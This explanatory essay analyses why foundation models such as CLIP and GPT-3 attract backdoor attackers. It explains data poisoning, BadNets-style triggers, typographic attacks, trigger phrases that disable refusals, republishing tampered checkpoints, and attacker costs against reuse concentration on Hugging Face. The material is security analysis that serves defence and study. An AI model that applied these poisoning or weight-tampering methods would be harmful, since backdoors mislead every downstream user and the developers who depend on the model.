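# Why large pretrained models such as CLIP and GPT-3 attract backdoor attackers

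## What CLIP and GPT-3 are, and what a backdoor is

A backdoor is behaviour that someone deliberately plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a visual pattern, a word or a phrase. Backdoors matter most in foundation models, which a developer trains once on broad data and other people then adapt to many tasks. A backdoor in a foundation model might carry over into everything built on it. CLIP, which relates images to text, and GPT-3, which writes text, are well-known foundation models from the American company OpenAI.

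A developer makes such a model in stages. The first and most expensive is pretraining, which trains the model on a very large, general dataset and produces its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A checkpoint is a saved file of the weights. Anyone who has the checkpoint can use it as it is or fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular use. A downstream system is the resulting classifier, application or further model. An open-weight model is one whose checkpoint anyone may download, even if the developer keeps the training data secret. People share many of these checkpoints on model hubs, which are public sites such as Hugging Face.

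### How CLIP learns

OpenAI announced CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining) in January 2021. It has two networks called encoders, one for images and one for text. Each encoder turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the input, and similar inputs get embeddings that are close together. The two encoders share one embedding space, so we can measure how close a photograph is to a sentence. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

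OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images with English text from the web. It collected them with 500,000 web queries and never released the collection, according to *Who's in and who's out* (2024), a study of how CLIP-based filters select training data.

Training proceeds in batches. In a batch of $N$ pairs, let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between image $i$ and text $j$. The contrastive loss, which training drives down, is

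$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The first logarithm is near zero when image $i$ lies much closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. The second is near zero when caption $i$ lies much closer to its own image than to the other images. The temperature $\tau$ controls how much small differences in similarity count.

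Take a batch of three pairs, with invented similarities from early in training and $\tau = 0.1$:

| | "a cat on a sofa" | "a stop sign" | "a green apple" |
|---|---|---|---|
| photo of a cat | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| photo of a stop sign | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| photo of an apple | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The formula converts each row into probabilities. The cat and stop sign photos each match their own captions with probability 0.84. The apple photo matches its own with a probability of only 0.24, because the cat caption is closer to it. Averaged over rows and columns, the loss is about 0.60 (equal probabilities for all three would give 1.10), and about four fifths of it comes from the apple. The next update therefore moves the apple photo and the apple caption closer together, and the apple photo away from the cat caption.

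The formula does not depend on whether a caption is true. If someone had paired the cat photo with the text "a green apple", training would have pulled the two together just as readily.

People mostly use the finished CLIP model in two ways, and *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) describes and attacks both. The first is as a feature extractor, where the user runs their own labelled images through CLIP's image encoder and trains a small classifier on the embeddings. The second is zero-shot classification, which needs no training on the task. The user writes a description of each class, such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog", and the image gets the label whose description has the nearest embedding. The public code repository for OpenAI's *CLIP* reports that the model, used this way, matched an earlier standard network, ResNet-50, on the ImageNet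 photo benchmark without any of the benchmark's 1.28 million labelled examples. The difference between the two uses matters to an attacker because a zero-shot classifier takes its answer directly from CLIP's embeddings, while the user of a feature extractor trains the last step on data the attacker never sees.

### How GPT-3 works, and who holds its weights

GPT-3 is a next-word predictor. (More exactly it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Given a text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

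$$P(w_1,\dots,w_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

Pretraining adjusts the model's weights so that it assigns a higher probability to real text. The model writes by producing one token, appending it to the text and repeating. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, ten times as many as any earlier non-sparse language model.

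GPT-3 was attractive to build on because users could direct it by prompting. The user states the task in ordinary words, perhaps with worked examples (typically 10 to 100 fit in the prompt), and the model continues the text. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, its accuracy was 64.3% with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. Prompting does not change the model's weights, so any backdoor in them remains.

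OpenAI released CLIP's weights but never released GPT-3's. Instead, it sold access to GPT-3 through an interface that let customers send text, receive text in return, and have the model trained on their own examples. When it opened this service in June 2020, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for keeping the models closed: revenue, the expense of running such large models, and the ability to cut off misuse after release. That September, it also licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products, according to a second announcement (OpenAI, 2020). After GPT-2 in 2019, OpenAI released no open-weight language models until August 2025, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's first new open-weight LLMs in six years are here*, and those were new models, not GPT-3. In March 2021, OpenAI added two more versions of CLIP to the checkpoints already public.

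Anyone can study, alter and re-upload CLIP, but outside researchers who want to test backdoors in GPT-type models have to work on other models and argue by analogy.

### Poisoning, backdoors and the marked stop sign

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples to change what the model learns. Carlini and Terzis write the victim's training set as $\mathcal{X}' = \mathcal{X} \cup \mathcal{P}$, where $\mathcal{X}$ is the clean data and $\mathcal{P}$ is a small set of poisoned examples. In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants an error on one chosen input, such as a particular photograph that the model should label "basketball". A backdoor is more general, since any input carrying the trigger should produce the attacker's result, and it takes more poisoned examples. On a dataset of three million captioned images, Carlini and Terzis had some success with three poisoned images for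 a targeted attack and used about 300 for a backdoor.

The standard example of a backdoor predates both models. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) used a traffic-sign detector and 8,612 images of American stop, speed-limit and warning signs. They added copies of stop signs with a small yellow square to the training data, relabelled as speed-limit signs, and left the network's design unchanged. The trained detector classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. On ordinary signs it was 89.3% accurate, compared with 90.0% for a detector trained without the altered images. They also photographed a stop sign near their office with a yellow Post-it note stuck on it, and the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

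Attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger on which the model does what the attacker chose (90.3% here). Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger (89.3%). An attacker needs both to be high. Gu and colleagues assume a user who tests the model on held-out images and rejects it if accuracy falls below some threshold, so a backdoor that lowers clean accuracy too far would not be deployed. A backdoor that works only occasionally is of little use to an attacker who gets one attempt or who risks being noticed with each failure.

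The clean accuracy in *BadNets* is an average over three classes, which hides a drop on ordinary speed-limit signs, from 88.3% to 82.9% when the trigger was a yellow square and to 76.3% when it was a picture of a bomb. A user who checked each class might well have become suspicious. Attack success also needs to be compared with results from a model without a backdoor. In a related test, where any wrong label counted as success, the yellow square cut the accuracy of a detector without one from 90.0% to 82.0% just by covering part of the sign. The backdoored detector's accuracy fell to 1.3%, so the backdoor clearly had an effect in that test.

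Gu and colleagues also tested the backdoor's persistence, meaning how well it survives later training on clean data. They retrained the final layers of a backdoored detector on clean images of Swedish signs, as a victim adapting the model might. The new detector correctly classified 74.9% of ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6% of those with the trigger, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for a detector adapted from a clean model. The backdoor had survived in a weaker form, since the trigger now caused extra errors rather than one chosen answer. Amplifying the neurons that responded to the trigger reduced accuracy on signs with the trigger to 45.1%, but also reduced accuracy on ordinary signs to 68.3%.

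### What does not count as a backdoor

An adversarial example is an input altered so that an honestly trained model gets it wrong. It is easy to confuse with a backdoor, because a sticker on a stop sign could be either an adversarial example or a backdoor trigger. Gu and colleagues describe adversarial examples as bugs in models that nobody tampered with. Someone exploiting such a bug must use a pattern the model already mishandles, while a backdoor attacker chooses the pattern in advance and can choose one that looks innocent. Gu and colleagues also expect backdoors to remain possible even if adversarial examples are eliminated, because neural networks are supposed to treat inputs with particular properties in special ways.

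The equivalent for language models is a jailbreak prompt, a text that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. An ordinary jailbreak isn't a backdoor, because it exploits a weakness that nobody planted. But if someone trains the model so that a secret phrase switches off its refusals, the model has a backdoor and the phrase is its trigger. An observer who saw only the prompt and the reply could not tell whether the jailbreak was ordinary or used a backdoor.

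Malware inside a model file is different from a backdoor in the model's weights. Some checkpoint formats can carry code that runs when a user loads the file. This code attacks the computer, and the weights stored with it may contain no backdoor. Saving the model again in a format that holds only numbers removes the code but would leave a backdoor in the weights untouched. People call both backdoors, but they need different defences.

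CLIP mistakes an apple for an iPod when the picture includes a handwritten note reading "iPod", as The Decoder reported. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) call this a typographic attack in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. When they overlaid "iPod" eight times on a photo of a meerkat, CLIP gave "iPod" 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. Adding the word "trash" to 1,000 ImageNet photographs made CLIP classify 95.4% of them as waste containers, though it changed under 8% of the pixels. Adding "meow" made CLIP classify only 46.5% as Siamese cats. Without added words, CLIP classified 74.2% of the images correctly.

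"Trash" works well as a trigger, even though nobody planted it. Its attack success rate is higher than the yellow square's, and it has no effect on ordinary inputs. According to the credits in Goh and colleagues, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first noticed that the model was learning to read. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) points to the likely cause. Many captions on the web repeat words that are visible in the image, so reading those words is an easy way to match an image with its caption.

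A behaviour should count as a backdoor only if someone changed the data, the training or the weights in order to produce it. But that intent can't be determined from a checkpoint alone. A test that searches for small patterns with large effects may find many that arose by accident, and a careful attacker could presumably make a planted trigger look like one of them.

An attacker who only wants to fool an image classifier once may not need a backdoor in CLIP, which makes planting one somewhat less appealing. A typographic attack like the one on the apple "requires no more technology than pen and paper," in OpenAI's words. However, anyone who looks at the picture can see the written word, and the attacker can only exploit associations CLIP already has. This is partly why an attacker might still plant a backdoor, whose trigger can be inconspicuous and can produce whatever output the attacker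 wants.

### Who could plant one

What an attacker can do depends on where they stand.

The weakest attacker is an outsider who can only publish web content and hope that a developer collects it for training. Carlini and Terzis assume this kind of attacker, who adds a few examples to the training data and has no further control over training or over what users do afterwards. CLIP and GPT-3 both learned from web data, so both were open to this attack in principle. Both models are now finished, and OpenAI collected CLIP's data in 2019, so content published today can only affect future models. Outsiders would find it hard to check whether someone poisoned CLIP's training data, since OpenAI never published it.

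A third party can plant a backdoor by altering a checkpoint and republishing it, which is called weight tampering and requires no access to the original training. Gu and colleagues considered this kind of attacker when they described a user who downloads a malicious model from an online repository and unknowingly adapts it. The attack is possible with CLIP because people commonly republish its checkpoints, mostly for useful purposes. For example, the company Cubert hosts an exact copy on Hugging Face, *OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14@336px checkpoint (mirror)*, along with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file that changes if the file does. An altered copy under a similar name could look much the same to a hurried user. This attacker can't alter GPT-3's checkpoint because it was never public.

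A dishonest original developer has the most power. In the threat model of *BadNets*, a malicious trainer can add data, change the training settings or write the weights by hand, as long as the resulting model passes the user's accuracy test. For CLIP and GPT-3, that developer would be OpenAI. This case is hypothetical, but an employee acting alone or an intruder with the same access could do the same. GPT-3's customers are more exposed than CLIP's users because they never receive the weights and can examine the model only by sending it text.

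### The argument in six premises

The claim that models like CLIP and GPT-3 attract backdoor attackers depends on six premises. Two of them, the cost of training and the concentration of reuse in a few models, determine how much a successful backdoor would be worth. The other four determine whether an attacker could get one to work at all. If any of those four fails for a given model, its popularity doesn't help the attacker.

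1. Training such a model is so costly that most people reuse one that somebody else trained. CLIP's users download it, and GPT-3's users rent it.
2. Reuse is concentrated. A great many downstream systems depend on a small number of checkpoints or hosted models, so one compromised model would reach many of them.
3. An attacker can put a backdoor in cheaply, compared with the cost of training, either through the training data or by changing the finished weights. Changing the weights is open to strangers only if the model is open-weight.
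4. The backdoor survives adaptation, including fine-tuning on clean data that the attacker has never seen.
5. The compromised model reaches users. Somebody must choose the altered checkpoint over the genuine one, or the developer must train on the poisoned data and ship the result.
6. Users cannot readily find the backdoor, whether they hold the weights, as with CLIP, or can only query the model, as with GPT-3.

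## What it costs to train such a model, and what it costs to attack one

The first premise is that people reuse CLIP and GPT-3 because training their own would cost too much. We can check this with arithmetic, using public information about both models.

### CLIP's training bill

OpenAI trained eight versions of CLIP. Five used a ResNet as the image encoder and three used a Vision Transformer, a newer design. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, give the hardware for the largest of each kind: 592 V100s for 18 days for the ResNet, and 256 V100s for 12 days for the Vision Transformer. The V100 was a graphics processor (GPU) that Nvidia sold for data centres. Multiplying processors by hours gives GPU-hours:

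$$592 \times 18 \times 24 = 255{,}744 \qquad\qquad 256 \times 12 \times 24 = 73{,}728$$

A single V100 GPU would have needed 29 years to train the ResNet and more than 8 to train the Vision Transformer. A laboratory with eight V100s would have needed about three and a half years for the ResNet and just over one for the Vision Transformer. The Vision Transformer needed less compute and also performed better. After one more pass over the data at higher resolution, it became the version that Radford and colleagues call "CLIP".

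### GPT-3's training bill

For a language model with $N$ weights trained on $D$ tokens, the standard estimate of the computation is $6ND$ operations. Each token costs about two operations per weight (a multiplication and an addition) to make the prediction, and about four more to work out how the weight should change. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens:

$$6 \times (1.75\times10^{11}) \times (3\times10^{11}) = 3.15\times10^{23}$$

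Brown and colleagues report $3.14\times10^{23}$. The match is reassuring about the arithmetic but isn't independent evidence, since they used the same kind of estimate.

Turning operations into time requires the speed the hardware actually reached. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, give OpenAI's own measurement of 24.6 trillion operations per second on each V100, about a fifth of the chip's advertised peak. At that speed GPT-3 took about 405 GPU-years, or 3.55 million GPU-hours. Spread over 10,000 V100s, that is 14.8 days. (Anyone who divided by the peak speed instead would get 80 GPU-years and think GPT-3 five times cheaper than it was.)

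The dollar figure depends on who owns the processors. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, charge a training run for the value its hardware loses while the run lasts:

$$\text{cost} \approx V \times \frac{\text{GPU-hours}}{8760} \times 0.322$$

Here $V$ is the value of one GPU when training starts, 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.322 is the yearly rate at which hardware loses value as better chips arrive. A V100 sold for $11,458 in 2018. Adding its share of the server and network brings that to about $23,800, and by early 2020 the total would have been worth about $13,700. Over 405 GPU-years, the loss is roughly $1.8 million.

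That covers only the final run. Cottier and colleagues estimate that a typical model's total computation, including experiments and failed attempts, is about 2.2 times that of the final run, and that the hardware cost for GPT-3's whole development was $4 million. Staff pay was additional, making up 29% to 49% of the total across the four models they examined. Their method may well underestimate costs. For the final run of OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3, it gives $700,000, compared with $1.98 million based on the training log. Two to five million dollars seems a fair range for GPT-3's final run.

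Buying the machines costs much more than the share of their value used up in training. At $23,800 each, 10,000 V100s would have cost about $240 million. OpenAI used part of a cluster that Microsoft provided. Others could have rented, and Cottier and colleagues find that cost estimates based on rental prices are, on average, about twice the owner's costs. For GPT-3, that means about $1 per V100 per hour, the price assumed from here on. A small customer without a long contract would probably have paid more.

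### What the largest models cost now

Training CLIP was never very expensive for a large company, and training GPT-3 no longer is. The research institute Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about $5\times10^{26}$ operations, 1,600 times as many as GPT-3's. Epoch AI estimated that the run cost about $490 million, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Training the Grok 4 AI cost $490 million*. The estimate relies largely on xAI's public statements, which Epoch AI warns are often vague.

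Epoch AI also finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training them 3.5-fold a year. Cottier and colleagues found that training costs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and projected that a single run would cost a billion dollars by the start of 2027. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, whose chart runs to July 2026, shows that the cost of the most expensive publicly known run has grown about tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023. At 2.4-fold a year, it would have grown about eighteenfold. Publicly known costs are therefore behind the projection, though they include only models whose cost outsiders can estimate.

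Some useful models cost less than this to train. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars, according to comments from Anthropic reported by Epoch AI. That is still far more than nearly everyone who builds on such a model can afford.

### The attacker's bill

An attacker can avoid almost all of this expense. The table gives every run in V100 GPU-hours, at $1 each.

| Training run | GPU-hours | Cost |
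|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, final run | 3,550,000 | $3.6 million |
| CLIP, largest ResNet | 255,744 | $256,000 |
| CLIP, largest Vision Transformer | 73,728 | $74,000 |
| Small CLIP-type model, 15 million pairs | 600 | $600 |
| Small CLIP-type model, 3 million pairs | 100 | $100 |
| Short fine-tuning run on CLIP's largest Vision Transformer | about 6 | $6 |

The last row concerns a third party who alters a public checkpoint. Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) show in *CleanCLIP* that an attacker can backdoor a CLIP model pretrained on 400 million pairs by fine-tuning it on poisoned data. Fine-tuning can be as short as their clean-up runs, which made 10 passes over 100,000 pairs, or a million examples. CLIP's pretraining made 32 passes over 400 million pairs, or 12.8 billion examples. If each example takes about the same computation, the shorter run needs 1/12,800 of the original total, which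 is about 6 GPU-hours, or $6. A real attacker would need several attempts and would use the hardware less efficiently, but even a hundred times that price would be $600.

Attackers cannot start from GPT-3's checkpoint, but anyone who can obtain the checkpoint of an open-weight model that imitates it can build on a training run that somebody else paid for.

An outsider who poisons web data pays nothing for training, because the developer trains the backdoor in along with everything else. The attacker pays to publish the content, and how much is needed is uncertain. Carlini and Terzis used about 300 images for a backdoor, which was 0.01% of their dataset. The same share of CLIP's 400 million pairs would be 40,000 images, but a few hundred might be enough if the number matters rather than the share. At $1.80 each, 40,000 images would match the rental cost of training the Vision Transformer.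 Posting an image usually costs far less than that, but developers collect only some of what is on the web, so the attacker would have to publish more images than the backdoor requires.

The outsider also has no cheap way to test the attack. An attacker who has altered a checkpoint can run it on a few thousand images and fix whatever doesn't work. After planting poisoned data on the web, though, the outsider has to wait for a developer to collect it, train on it and release the model, or pay what the developer would to train a full-size copy. In practice, outsiders would probably test on a small model and hope that the attack also worked on the large one. Their attack is cheap to launch but unreliable, which matters to an attacker with a particular victim in mind.

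For a dishonest employee of the developer, the extra cost is close to nothing, since the employer is already paying for the run.

### Retraining after a backdoor is found

The high cost of training also helps the attacker after someone discovers the backdoor. The surest remedy is to discard the weights and retrain on clean data, since the new model inherits nothing from the old weights, but fewer people can afford this than any other remedy.

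OpenAI faced a milder version of this choice with GPT-3. Its researchers tried to remove from the training data any text that also appeared in their planned tests, so that the model could not score well by having seen the answers. A bug in the filter left some of the overlaps in, and they found it only after the model was finished. Brown and colleagues wrote that "due to the cost of training it was not feasible to retrain the model," so they measured the effect on the test scores instead.

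OpenAI might have paid to retrain the model if the fault had been a backdoor, which is more serious than an inflated test score. Still, the episode shows that a developer can find a fault in its training data and keep the weights. The few million dollars was presumably only part of the difficulty, because a second run would also have taken thousands of GPUs away from other work for two weeks.

Besides money, retraining requires clean data, so the developer has to know which examples were poisoned. Training on the same web collection would plant the same backdoor again. CLIP's users don't even have OpenAI's data, so they could retrain only on some other collection, which would produce a different model. Its embeddings would not match the old ones, so anyone who had stored CLIP embeddings or trained a classifier on them would have to redo that work.

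This is why Bansal and colleagues try to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning. They point out that fine-tuning needs neither heavy computation nor the original data, and their clean dataset is only 3.3% the size of their pretraining data. But fine-tuning starts from the old weights, so defenders have to test whether the backdoor is gone.

### Whether cost really forces reuse

The price of any fixed level of ability falls quickly, and this weakens the premise. Suppose somebody repeated GPT-3's training exactly, on H100s, a later Nvidia chip. Epoch AI converts operations into dollars by dividing them by the chip's peak speed ($9.89\times10^{14}$ operations per second for the H100) and by the fraction of that speed the run achieves, then multiplying by the rental price. With 40% of peak speed and $2 an hour, both assumptions, the calculation is

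$$\frac{3.14\times10^{23}}{9.89\times10^{14}\times 0.4\times 3600}\times \$2 \approx \$440{,}000$$

That is about an eighth of the 2020 rental figure. It roughly matches the long-run trend that Cottier and colleagues use, in which a dollar buys about 38% more computation each year, or seven times as much after six years. At that rate, CLIP's largest Vision Transformer would now cost about $11,000.

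OpenAI trained GPT-3, a very large model, on comparatively little text, but developers have since moved towards smaller models trained on far more text. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a study of how to select multilingual training data, lists a three-billion-weight model that took $1.8\times10^{22}$ operations to train, about a seventeenth of GPT-3's total. Training a model of that kind would cost about $25,000, and it could probably do GPT-3's work on many tasks. For those tasks, cost no longer forces anyone to rely on GPT-3, even if it did in 2020.

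Some small models are also expensive to train. Qwen3-1.7B, an open-weight model on the same list, runs on modest hardware and has about a hundredth of GPT-3's weights. But its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, which took $3.7\times10^{23}$ operations, more than GPT-3 took. At the H100 prices above, that would cost about $520,000, and the eight-billion-weight version would cost about $2.4 million. Developers can justify such spending because many people will use the result, but a company that wanted a small model for one product usually couldn't.

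The other objection is that people also reuse models they could afford to train. BadNets warned about backdoors in downloaded networks in 2017, when those networks were far smaller than CLIP, so people evidently had reasons for downloading models other than the price of GPUs.

Training an accurate CLIP model takes a large amount of data as well as computation. Radford and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 version on a public photo collection, and it reached about 11.5% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet within one GPU-day. Bansal and colleagues used two GPUs and three million image-caption pairs, and their models reached about 19%. OpenAI's best CLIP reaches 76.2% on the same test. A small CLIP model is therefore affordable to train, but much less accurate. More computation alone wouldn't close the gap. When Radford and colleagues filtered a public set of 100 million photographs for usable English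 captions, only 15 million were left, so OpenAI assembled its own collection.

Training such a model also takes skill and time. The staff costs that Cottier and colleagues found pay for people who know how to run such a project and who must monitor a large run throughout. BLOOM, an open language model of GPT-3's size, had one or two hardware failures a week during training on 384 GPUs.

Cost forces the reuse of frontier models, because almost nobody can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on an alternative. Many companies could pay for the GPUs to train a model like CLIP, but they reuse it anyway because a free download also saves them the data collection and the staff. The reason for reuse doesn't matter to an attacker. It makes a difference only after the backdoor is discovered, when a user of a small model may be able to train or commission a replacement, while a user of a frontier model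 has to wait for the developer.

### The same costs limit the experiments

Researchers who study these attacks, like developers, have to pay for training. Carlini and Terzis used about 100 GPU-hours for each model they trained on three million pairs and 600 for each model they trained on 15 million. Because the same attack may succeed in one run and fail in the next, they trained 32 models at each of three poisoning rates. That single backdoor experiment took nearly 10,000 GPU-hours. Using larger models and datasets was "prohibitively expensive", so they studied the effect of scale by shrinking both.

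"Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning" did not test its attack on CLIP's full 400 million pairs. Training CLIP's largest Vision Transformer 96 times would have taken 7.1 million GPU-hours, twice as much as training GPT-3. The paper's largest dataset was about a 27th the size of CLIP's, and its image encoder was a ResNet-50. OpenAI's largest ResNet takes about 64 times as much computation. Any claim about web poisoning at CLIP's scale is therefore an extrapolation from smaller models.

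Altering an existing checkpoint is cheaper, and the evidence on it is more direct, because neither attackers nor researchers have to pretrain the model. Bansal and colleagues also pretrained on only three million pairs, to fit their storage and computing power. But they could test the checkpoint attack at full scale by fine-tuning a CLIP model already trained on 400 million pairs. Outside researchers didn't have GPT-3's weights, so the most they could do was have OpenAI fine-tune the model on their examples.

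## How many systems depend on a few checkpoints

An attacker gains far more from a backdoor if everyone builds on the same few checkpoints. If people used thousands of different ones, no single backdoor would reach many users, even if nearly all of them reused a model that somebody else trained.

### The argument from shared flaws

Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, introduced the term "foundation model" and used GPT-3 and CLIP as examples. They argued that developers increasingly adapt the same few models, so improvements and defects in the original carry over to the models built on it. They compared such a model's role in security to that of an operating system, which attracts attackers because so many applications run on it.

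*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* states that all adapted models blindly inherit any flaw in the foundation model, but its security chapter says only that poisoning the foundation model "might impact all adapted applications". The more cautious claim seems right. In *BadNets*, the backdoor was weaker after retraining on Swedish signs, so how much of a backdoor an adapted model inherits needs to be measured case by case.

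Bommasani and colleagues also thought such poisoning would be easy, because developers collect training data from the web with little checking. For example, an attacker might put hateful text about a company on a few web pages that Reddit users link to. This was plausible because OpenAI had gathered some of GPT-3's training text by following links from Reddit.

"On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" (2021) states that almost all leading language systems were adapted from a handful of models, such as Google's BERT, but it gives no count and little other evidence of how few models people build on.

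### How concentrated downloads are

The best evidence comes from Hugging Face's download logs, which cover open-weight models like CLIP but not GPT-3. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed the complete weekly logs from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. The remaining 851,000 of 1.88 million models accounted for 97.6% of downloads.

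They then took the 200 most downloaded models of each week. The same names recur so often that 265 weekly lists contained only 2,875 different models, and these received 49.6% of all downloads. In other words, about 0.15% of the models on the site received half the downloads. (Hugging Face (2026) gives the same 49.6% for the top 200 models alone, which is probably a slip, since 200 was the length of each weekly list.)

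Later counts are just as uneven. Among the 3,000 most downloaded models on 9 July 2026, the top ten received 24.8% of downloads and the top 100 received 53.4%, according to Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) found that 1.5% of repositories received 99.2% of downloads. An analysis published on Hugging Face covered the 50 most downloaded accounts and found that models with fewer than a billion weights, such as CLIP, received 92% of downloads where the model's size was known.

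Downloads are a poor measure of users, though. AI World points out that one person may download a model repeatedly, sometimes just to raise its count. Longpre and colleagues note that software also adds downloads, as when automated tests for vLLM, a program for running language models, download a small Meta model that hardly anyone uses.

Repeat downloads seem to inflate download counts greatly. Friedman's top model had 255.4 million downloads, or 9.1% of his group's total, so the whole group had about 2.8 billion. That total probably covers one month, since Hugging Face normally displays monthly figures. Longpre and colleagues, who removed repeat downloads, counted 2.2 billion over five years. Growth since 2025 might explain some of the difference, but surely not most of it.

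To filter out automated traffic, Longpre and colleagues also ranked models using only downloads from the first year after each model's creation. CLIP's largest Vision Transformer, ViT-L/14, came fourth with 2.1% of those downloads. This filter works well for tracking newly popular models but poorly for assessing backdoor risk. An old model that still runs inside many products is valuable to an attacker, and the filter discards nearly all the evidence of such use.

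Concentration fell between 2022 and 2024, when thousands of volunteers began adapting image generators, and started rising again in 2025. Groups that repackage other people's models have also become popular. Three of them received over 22% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. A backdoor introduced by one of these groups could reach many users even if the original developer's file was clean.

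### What the family trees add

Download counts measure a model's popularity but don't record which other models developers built from it. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced these links for 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. They built family trees from the tags that uploaders can add to name the model they started from.

One tree begins with IBM's Granite 3.1 language model and contains 147 models over five generations. A backdoor in IBM's model could reach the whole tree. Eighteen models come directly from IBM's. Five of these are fine-tuned versions and the rest are quantized, meaning their weights are stored with less precision to save memory. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tuned, have descendants of their own, so a backdoor planted in a quantized copy would not spread to other models.

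Laufer and colleagues found 191,072 fine-tuning links across the site. In 40,922 cases the parent was also fine-tuned, and in 10,965 of those the grandparent was too. Each model in these trees has one parent, so about 21% of fine-tuned models are at least two steps from their base and 6% are at least three. A few trees have nearly 40 generations, but many consist mainly of one popular model and its direct descendants.

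Their figures also make it possible to calculate how concentrated fine-tuning is. Call two models siblings if developers fine-tuned both from the same parent. A parent with $n$ children has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of siblings, and Laufer and colleagues counted 119,795,843 pairs altogether. Each pair gives two models one sibling each, so the average number of siblings per fine-tuned model is

$$\frac{2\times 119{,}795{,}843}{191{,}072}\approx 1{,}254$$

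A few very large families pull this average up. Economists measure concentration by adding the squares of competitors' market shares. By that measure, fine-tuning is as concentrated as if all 191,072 models came from about 150 equally popular parent models.

The models most often used as a base for other models are not the most downloaded ones. FLUX.1-dev, an image generator from Black Forest Labs, had the most derived models in 2025, and The AI Wire reports that Alibaba's Qwen models had become the most common base by August 2026.

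These trees are incomplete, because tagging depends on the uploader and companies rarely upload the models they fine-tune for themselves. For the most downloaded models, Longpre and colleagues had people check the lineage by hand. Of the downloads, 21% were of models fine-tuned from another model, 16% were of models whose pretraining someone had continued, and 4% were of quantized models. They put the share for models derived two or more times at 7%, but the second-round figures they list add up to 16%, so the 7% is rough.

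Derived models also tend to have less documentation. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent model's description is about twice as long as its child's, and that about 30% of derived models have text marked as automatically generated. Someone who downloads a model several generations removed from the original may learn little about where its weights came from.

### CLIP inside other systems

Developers also reuse models as components of larger models, but the family trees mostly leave out this kind of reuse. CLIP has spread most widely as a component.

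Direct downloads of CLIP are still very high for a model from 2021. The page with OpenAI's *Model Card* for ViT-B/32, a smaller version, showed 23.7 million for the month to late July 2026. For ViT-L/14, Hugging Face showed 28.8 million in late April and 33 million in late May, but OpenAI's *Model Card* showed 6.4 million in late August. The number of real users is very unlikely to have fallen by four fifths in three months, so automated downloads probably made up much of the spring total. Even the August figure is far above the 398,000 that Hugging Face showed in April for ViT-H, a larger CLIP-type model from the non-profit LAION. OpenAI's model cards describe any deployed use of CLIP, commercial or not, as out of scope, but developers have put it into products.

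The first versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in 2022, contain the text encoder from CLIP ViT-L/14. The encoder turns the user's prompt into a series of embeddings, and a second network generates a picture to match them. The developers trained the second network but left the encoder unchanged. If someone replaced the encoder with a copy that treated a trigger phrase as a different phrase, the generator could draw the wrong thing. A backdoor confined to CLIP's image encoder would not affect this process.

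LLaVA, an open assistant from 2023 that answers questions about pictures, uses the image encoder from CLIP's ViT-L/14 model. Its developers connected the encoder to a language model through a small network that converts image features into a form the language model can use. A backdoored encoder might produce cat-like features for a marked photograph of a dog, and LLaVA would then describe a cat. However, LLaVA takes features from inside the encoder instead of the final embedding, so a backdoor that changed only the last step would not carry over.

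Longpre and colleagues list the ten most downloaded models created in the year to August 2025, and four of them contain parts of CLIP. These four account for 5.5% of downloads of models created that year: two copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2.4% and 1.1%), a package of text encoders for FLUX.1 (1.2%), and a converted ViT-B/32 (0.8%). Some people who downloaded the FLUX.1 package may have wanted only its other encoder, which is not from CLIP.

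Some reuse doesn't appear in the download counts. Cubert uses its copy of CLIP in its software, Cuvis.AI, and Hugging Face doesn't track downloads of that copy. Developers also use CLIP to filter image-text pairs when they collect training data. A backdoor in CLIP might then let mislabelled pictures with the trigger into a new model's training set, even if the new model contained none of CLIP's weights.

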